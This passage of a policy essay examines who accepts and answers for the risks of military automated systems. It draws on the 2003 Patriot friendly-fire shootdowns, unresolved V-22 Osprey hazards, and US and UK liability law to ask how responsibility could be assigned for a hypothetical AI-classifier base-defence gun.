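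They also argue that haste may weaken the force itself. Commercial models give an enemy extra ways to attack, such as corrupting a model's training data or altering its parameters. If an enemy tampered with a model that the gun's vendor used, a 30-day adoption target could put the flaw into all 200 guns before testers found it. A force that adopted models more slowly would have older software but might avoid having the same flaw everywhere at once.

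Supporters of speed can reply that rivals won't wait for a public debate, and Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades. In the Department of War strategy, Hegseth treats learning speed as decisive, with troops trying a system, developers hearing about its faults within days, and updates arriving faster than the enemy can adapt. Supporters can also answer the complaint about democracy by pointing out that an elected president chose Hegseth and the Senate confirmed him, though neither vote was about how many deaths from AI mistakes would be acceptable.

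Learning from use works well for frequent, harmless faults, such as a screen that freezes. It works badly for the gun's worst hazard because, even without the lock or the corridor, a shooting would happen at any one base only about once in 20 years, and the developer would hear about it only after the crew had died. The benefit of speed also depends on the system. A gun for a base under nightly attack may save lives this week, but nobody has shown what a headquarters gains by adopting a new language model after 30 days instead of 90.

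A public limit wouldn't have to slow down each decision. Congress could hold one debate on how much risk to crews and civilians is tolerable at each level of threat, and officials could then apply the agreed numbers in hours. Agreeing on those numbers would take much longer, and until then each approval would still depend on an official's own view of how much harm a delay would do.

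## What happened when accepted risks went wrong, and who answered for it?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. In 2022 and 2023, four crashes of the V-22 Osprey killed 20 American service members. People in the armed forces had known about some of the weaknesses in both systems for years. Neither was a learning system, so these cases are better evidence of how organisations handle known hazards than of how classifiers fail.

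### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, its software classifies the object, and its launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, gives the history of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in more crowded skies, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

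In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software's criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery asked the aircraft's transponder for an encrypted reply and got none, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted check. (If the whole transponder had lost power, that check would have failed too, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.)

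The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired, and both airmen died. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

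Commanders wanted another check before batteries fired again, so they had them keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

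US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, gave a different account. It concluded that two batteries and the command post had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the command post had ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's report made the others more confident, but the reports were not independent, because both batteries used the same kind of system and the command post relied on what they told it. Two base-defence guns with the same classifier could likewise confirm each other's mistakes.

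### What the Army knew

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support to fix it. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, and says similar incidents occurred in later tests. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 war. Meanwhile, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

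The money spent on the Patriot probably saved lives. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused any damage. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Commanders also feared chemical warheads. An official could therefore defend the decision to use the Patriot in Iraq, even after it shot down friendly aircraft. It is much harder to defend using it with overly broad criteria, missing identification codes and crews who had learned to trust it, since the Army could have changed all of these without giving up missile defence.

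As with the gun, the risk level depends on how exposure is measured. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down one aircraft in every 20,500 sorties, close to the hypothetical gun's rate of one in 20,000 passes without its trigger lock. But the Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 batteries in the field had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were four million, the rate was one shootdown in two million observations, which the US safety standard would class as Improbable, making the risk Medium. If exposure is measured by the 30-day campaign instead, two shootdowns would be classed as Frequent, making the risk High.

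People had written the criteria the Patriot applied, so the British inquiry could read them and conclude that they were too broad, which it couldn't have done with a trained classifier. The shootdowns show that a human operator can be a weak safeguard when training and time pressure favour firing, regardless of how the software was made. They provide no evidence on whether a trained classifier would have made fewer mistakes, or on what happens after retraining.

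After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm this mitigation would have done.

### The V-22's open hazards

The joint programme office for the V-22, a tiltrotor aircraft flown by three services, had produced 79 risk assessments of the aircraft's systems since 2010. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reported that 34 of these were unresolved in June 2025. Six concerned general dangers of military flying that officials had accepted for the life of the programme. The other 28 had been unresolved for a median of about nine years, and GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reported that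 17 of them were between six and 14 years old.

The Navy's review, published the same day as GAO's report, also counted 28 unresolved risks, though these may not be the same ones. All 28 could cause a catastrophe. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that 12 were rated Remote in likelihood, which makes a Catastrophic risk Serious, and 16 Improbable, which makes it Medium. Under the Pentagon's current rules, the programme manager may accept those 16 without a user's formal agreement. Six of the 12 Serious risks had already occurred, in 74 in-flight events, three of them catastrophic.

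The V-22 had 12 mishaps of the most severe class in four years, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Seven involved failures of parts that the programme had already identified as risks.

One hazard is a clutch that slips and then re-engages with a sudden surge of power. The programme first saw this in 2010 and rated it Serious. It redesigned the clutch, ran tests and changed its procedures, but the Navy's review found that the programme had no effective mitigation against the worst outcome until 2023, when it limited how long crews could use the part. A crash caused by the clutch had killed five Marines in 2022.

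Another hazard is impurities in the steel of the gears, which can make them crack. The Air Current reported that the Navy had known of it for more than a decade without telling the aircraft's operators. Engineering reports suggested that it was the likely root cause of the crash that killed eight people off Japan in November 2023. A purer steel would cut such failures by an estimated 85 per cent, but the expected rate of catastrophic failure would still be at least one in a million flight hours. If p is the rate with the old steel, then

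0.15 × p ≥ 1/1,000,000, so p ≥ 1/150,000.

The old gears were expected to fail catastrophically at least once in about 150,000 flight hours. The risk level is Serious with either steel because the Remote band is so wide. Fixes to the gearbox will take until 2034.

An unresolved risk has not necessarily been accepted. GAO describes 19 of the 34 as "open", meaning the programme had identified them but had not yet analysed them or responded with a fix or a procedure. According to The Air Current, the Navy's review calls some of its unresolved risks "accepted" and others "controlled". Neither account shows whether an official had signed for each risk before crews flew with it, as the safety standard requires.

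The division between technical and operational risk also caused trouble. Units told GAO that maintenance crews were overstretched and aircrews inexperienced. The services control personnel and training, so the programme office treated these problems as out of scope and nobody analysed them as risks. Yet human error during operations accounted for 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious accidents, and equipment failure for 73. Officials told GAO that the two often occur together. For the gun, the equivalent would be a programme that tracked the classifier's errors but not the soldier's fatigue.

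In its defence, the programme had difficult engineering problems, changing budgets and three services with different priorities. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy command for aircraft, also said its review had reaffirmed the V-22's airworthiness "under established controls". The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, including one to decide who is responsible for resolving known risks on time, but all five were still open in July 2026.

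The V-22 reviews show that recording a hazard in a database doesn't get it fixed, even after people have died from it. They can't show how quickly an assessment of a classifier would go out of date. A 2016 assessment of a gear's steel may still be roughly right because a gear, unlike a classifier, gets no monthly updates.

### The school in Minab

In 2026 a deadly strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, during the American campaign there. It remains unclear what part AI-assisted targeting played, if any, or who had approved its use. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their general concern is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what happened at Minab.

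### Discipline and command responsibility

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the "young men responsible".

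The recommended reprimand was for someone closely involved in the shot. The people who had chosen the automatic mode, shortened the training or left the identification system unrepaired were much less directly involved, and each of their decisions probably seemed ordinary at the time.

The doctrine of command responsibility can make superiors accountable only for violations of the law of war. Articles 86 and 87 of the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol require commanders to prevent and report violations by the people under them. A commander can be responsible for a subordinate's violation if they knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Supreme Court upheld a Japanese general's conviction on a similar principle in 1946.

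The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit accidents like the Patriot shootdowns. Mistakenly firing on your own side isn't normally a war crime, and a classifier isn't a subordinate whom a commander can punish. The engineers and acquisition officials who approved the gun aren't under the base commander's orders either. The doctrine might apply if a commander knew that soldiers were repeatedly firing at civilian air ambulances without checking the classifier's labels, and did nothing. Commanders are also directly responsible for their own unlawful orders.

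Records matter because a commander's responsibility depends so much on what they knew. The Cove proposes that units review each strike that relied on AI and record the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about its training data. With such a record for the gun, the next commander could learn about earlier errors. That commander would also find it harder to plead ignorance, so some commanders may have a reason not to want a record.

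### Why American families can rarely sue

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court ruled that service members can't sue the federal government for injuries arising from their military service. The rule also stops families from suing over deaths. Congress has since allowed claims for some medical malpractice in military hospitals, but that exception would not help a helicopter crew. Villagers near an overseas base would face other barriers, because the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad and claims over wartime combat.

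White's widow sued Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, alleging that the system often misidentified friendly aircraft and that Raytheon knew this. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about the Patriot's limits, set acceptable ones and decided to deploy it anyway. In *White v. Raytheon Company*, Judge Stearns (2008) accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But he dismissed the suit because Raytheon couldn't defend itself fairly without revealing military secrets, including how the identification software worked and when crews were allowed to fire. The court therefore never decided whether the Patriot was defective or whether the Army had knowingly accepted the risk.

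Raytheon also wanted to use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. The defence protects a company from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the company warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The Court reasoned that the government is immune when it makes such design choices itself, and would lose much of the benefit of that immunity if contractors had to pay damages and raised their prices to cover them.

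It is unclear how this test would apply to a learned component. If the government specified only a maximum error rate for the gun's classifier, a crew member's family could argue that nobody had approved the design feature that killed the crew, because nobody knew what the classifier had learned. The company could answer that the error rate was the specification and that the classifier met it. A vendor that replaced the model without telling anyone would be in a weaker position, since the government would not have approved the new version. The third condition also gives vendors a reason to disclose that a classifier performs poorly on one rare type of helicopter, although a vendor that never tested for this weakness would not know to disclose it.

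White's case was not unusual. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, a court dismissed a suit over the weapons on USS Stark, a frigate that Iraqi missiles hit in 1987. The court relied on the state secrets privilege and, alternatively, on the principle that courts shouldn't judge certain military decisions. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the manufacturer of an American missile that struck US Marines raised the same two objections and the contractor defence. The Marines' families alleged that the missile was badly made, not badly designed. That distinction could matter for software too, for example if one gun received a corrupted copy of an otherwise sound classifier.

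Under these rules, a signed risk acceptance might leave the crew's families with nobody to sue. If an official signs to accept the risk of the classifier's known errors, the signature helps the company show that the government knew about the danger and chose to go ahead. The company may then escape liability, while *Feres* protects the government from the families' lawsuits. The official could still face discipline or a ruined career.

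### The British alternative

British service members have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence since 1987, but "combat immunity" bars claims over decisions made in the heat of battle. The UK Supreme Court considered how far that immunity extends in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). One group of claims arose after one British tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003. The claimants said the ministry should have provided better equipment for identifying friendly vehicles and better training in recognising them. Other claims concerned soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Land Rovers.

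The ministry asked the court to throw out the claims before trial, but the judges refused by four votes to three. The majority interpreted combat immunity narrowly, to cover decisions made during or close to fighting but not automatically earlier decisions about equipment and training. They also warned that courts must not impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces. Lord Mance, one of the dissenters, feared that the ruling would lead to the "judicialisation of war". The ruling allowed the claimants to try to prove that the ministry had been negligent, but did not decide whether it had been.

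If the gun were British, the law would probably protect a commander who left it on during a drone attack. It might not protect the ministry for deciding two years earlier to buy the gun without a second way of identifying helicopters, or to give crews only a day's training. This division roughly matches the one between operational and technical risk, and it puts more legal pressure on the people who have time to consider their decisions.

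Frequent updates would blur the division between procurement and combat. Suppose the enemy changes tactics on Monday, the developer retrains the classifier by Friday, and the new version shoots down a helicopter on Saturday. Retraining resembles procurement, but here it would also be a response to fighting already under way. *Smith* doesn't settle how to classify it. A court might consider whether officials had time to test the new version properly, in which case a force that updates very quickly could have more legal protection than one that updates more slowly.

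### Does a signature fix responsibility or spread it?

A signed risk acceptance identifies one person who decided to go ahead, but many of the decisions that make a system dangerous never need a signature. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) divide the people around a military AI system into developers, who build it; users, who rely on it; and integrators, who fit it into an existing organisation. Integrators include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in how people use machines. One person may belong to more than one group. Müller and colleagues argue that debates about responsibility focus on developers and users and tend to overlook integrators, especially when integrators do their job well.

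They write about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, rather than about weapons, but their categories also suit the Tornado's loss. The table shows one way to sort the causes of that loss. The British inquiry didn't use these categories, so some causes could reasonably go in another group.

| Contributory factor | Group best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The missile criteria were too broad for Iraq | Developers and integrators |
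| The cockpit might not show that the transponder had lost power | The Tornado's developers |
| Nobody had loaded the unencrypted identification codes | Integrators |
| The battery began work without its communications equipment | Integrators |
| Planners set the return route without allowing for the Patriots' positions | Integrators |
| The crew fired without waiting | Users, and those who trained them |

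An official who accepted the Patriot's technical risk years earlier could not have known about the missing codes or the delayed equipment. The crew knew the equipment was delayed but had a minute to decide. Integrators had the best chance of noticing that several safeguards were missing at the same time, but they might not have had to sign for any risk.

Müller and colleagues give an older example of poor integration, from the Second World War. Japanese forces trusted their codes but reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers discover the plan to attack Midway. The developers could have said that their code was sound, and the users could have said that they had followed normal practice. With the gun, a developer could likewise cite good test results and a soldier could cite the label on the screen, though nobody had checked whether the screen gave the soldier enough information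 to disagree.

Having many people sign off can make this worse, because when many failures contribute to a death, each person can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it. In White's case, Raytheon listed seven ways the military's own conduct might have broken the chain of cause and effect. They included the officer's failure to check the target's data or stop the interceptor, and the decision not to connect the Patriot to other air defences, although a radar aircraft was correctly tracking the F/A-18 as friendly. Raytheon also suggested that White might not have switched his transponder on. The company had an interest in making this argument, but several of its points came from military investigators.

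Signatures still help if each one covers something specific. The risk acceptance for the gun could name the person who keeps the corridor closed, the person who loads the transponder codes and the person who decides what the soldier sees on the screen. Before the gun went into service, and again after any change that affected their work, each would confirm that the work was done. The acquisition official would remain responsible for accepting the risk, and the commander for using the gun. If the gun then shot down a helicopter because nobody had loaded the codes, investigators would know whose job it was to load them and whether that person had the equipment and time to do it.
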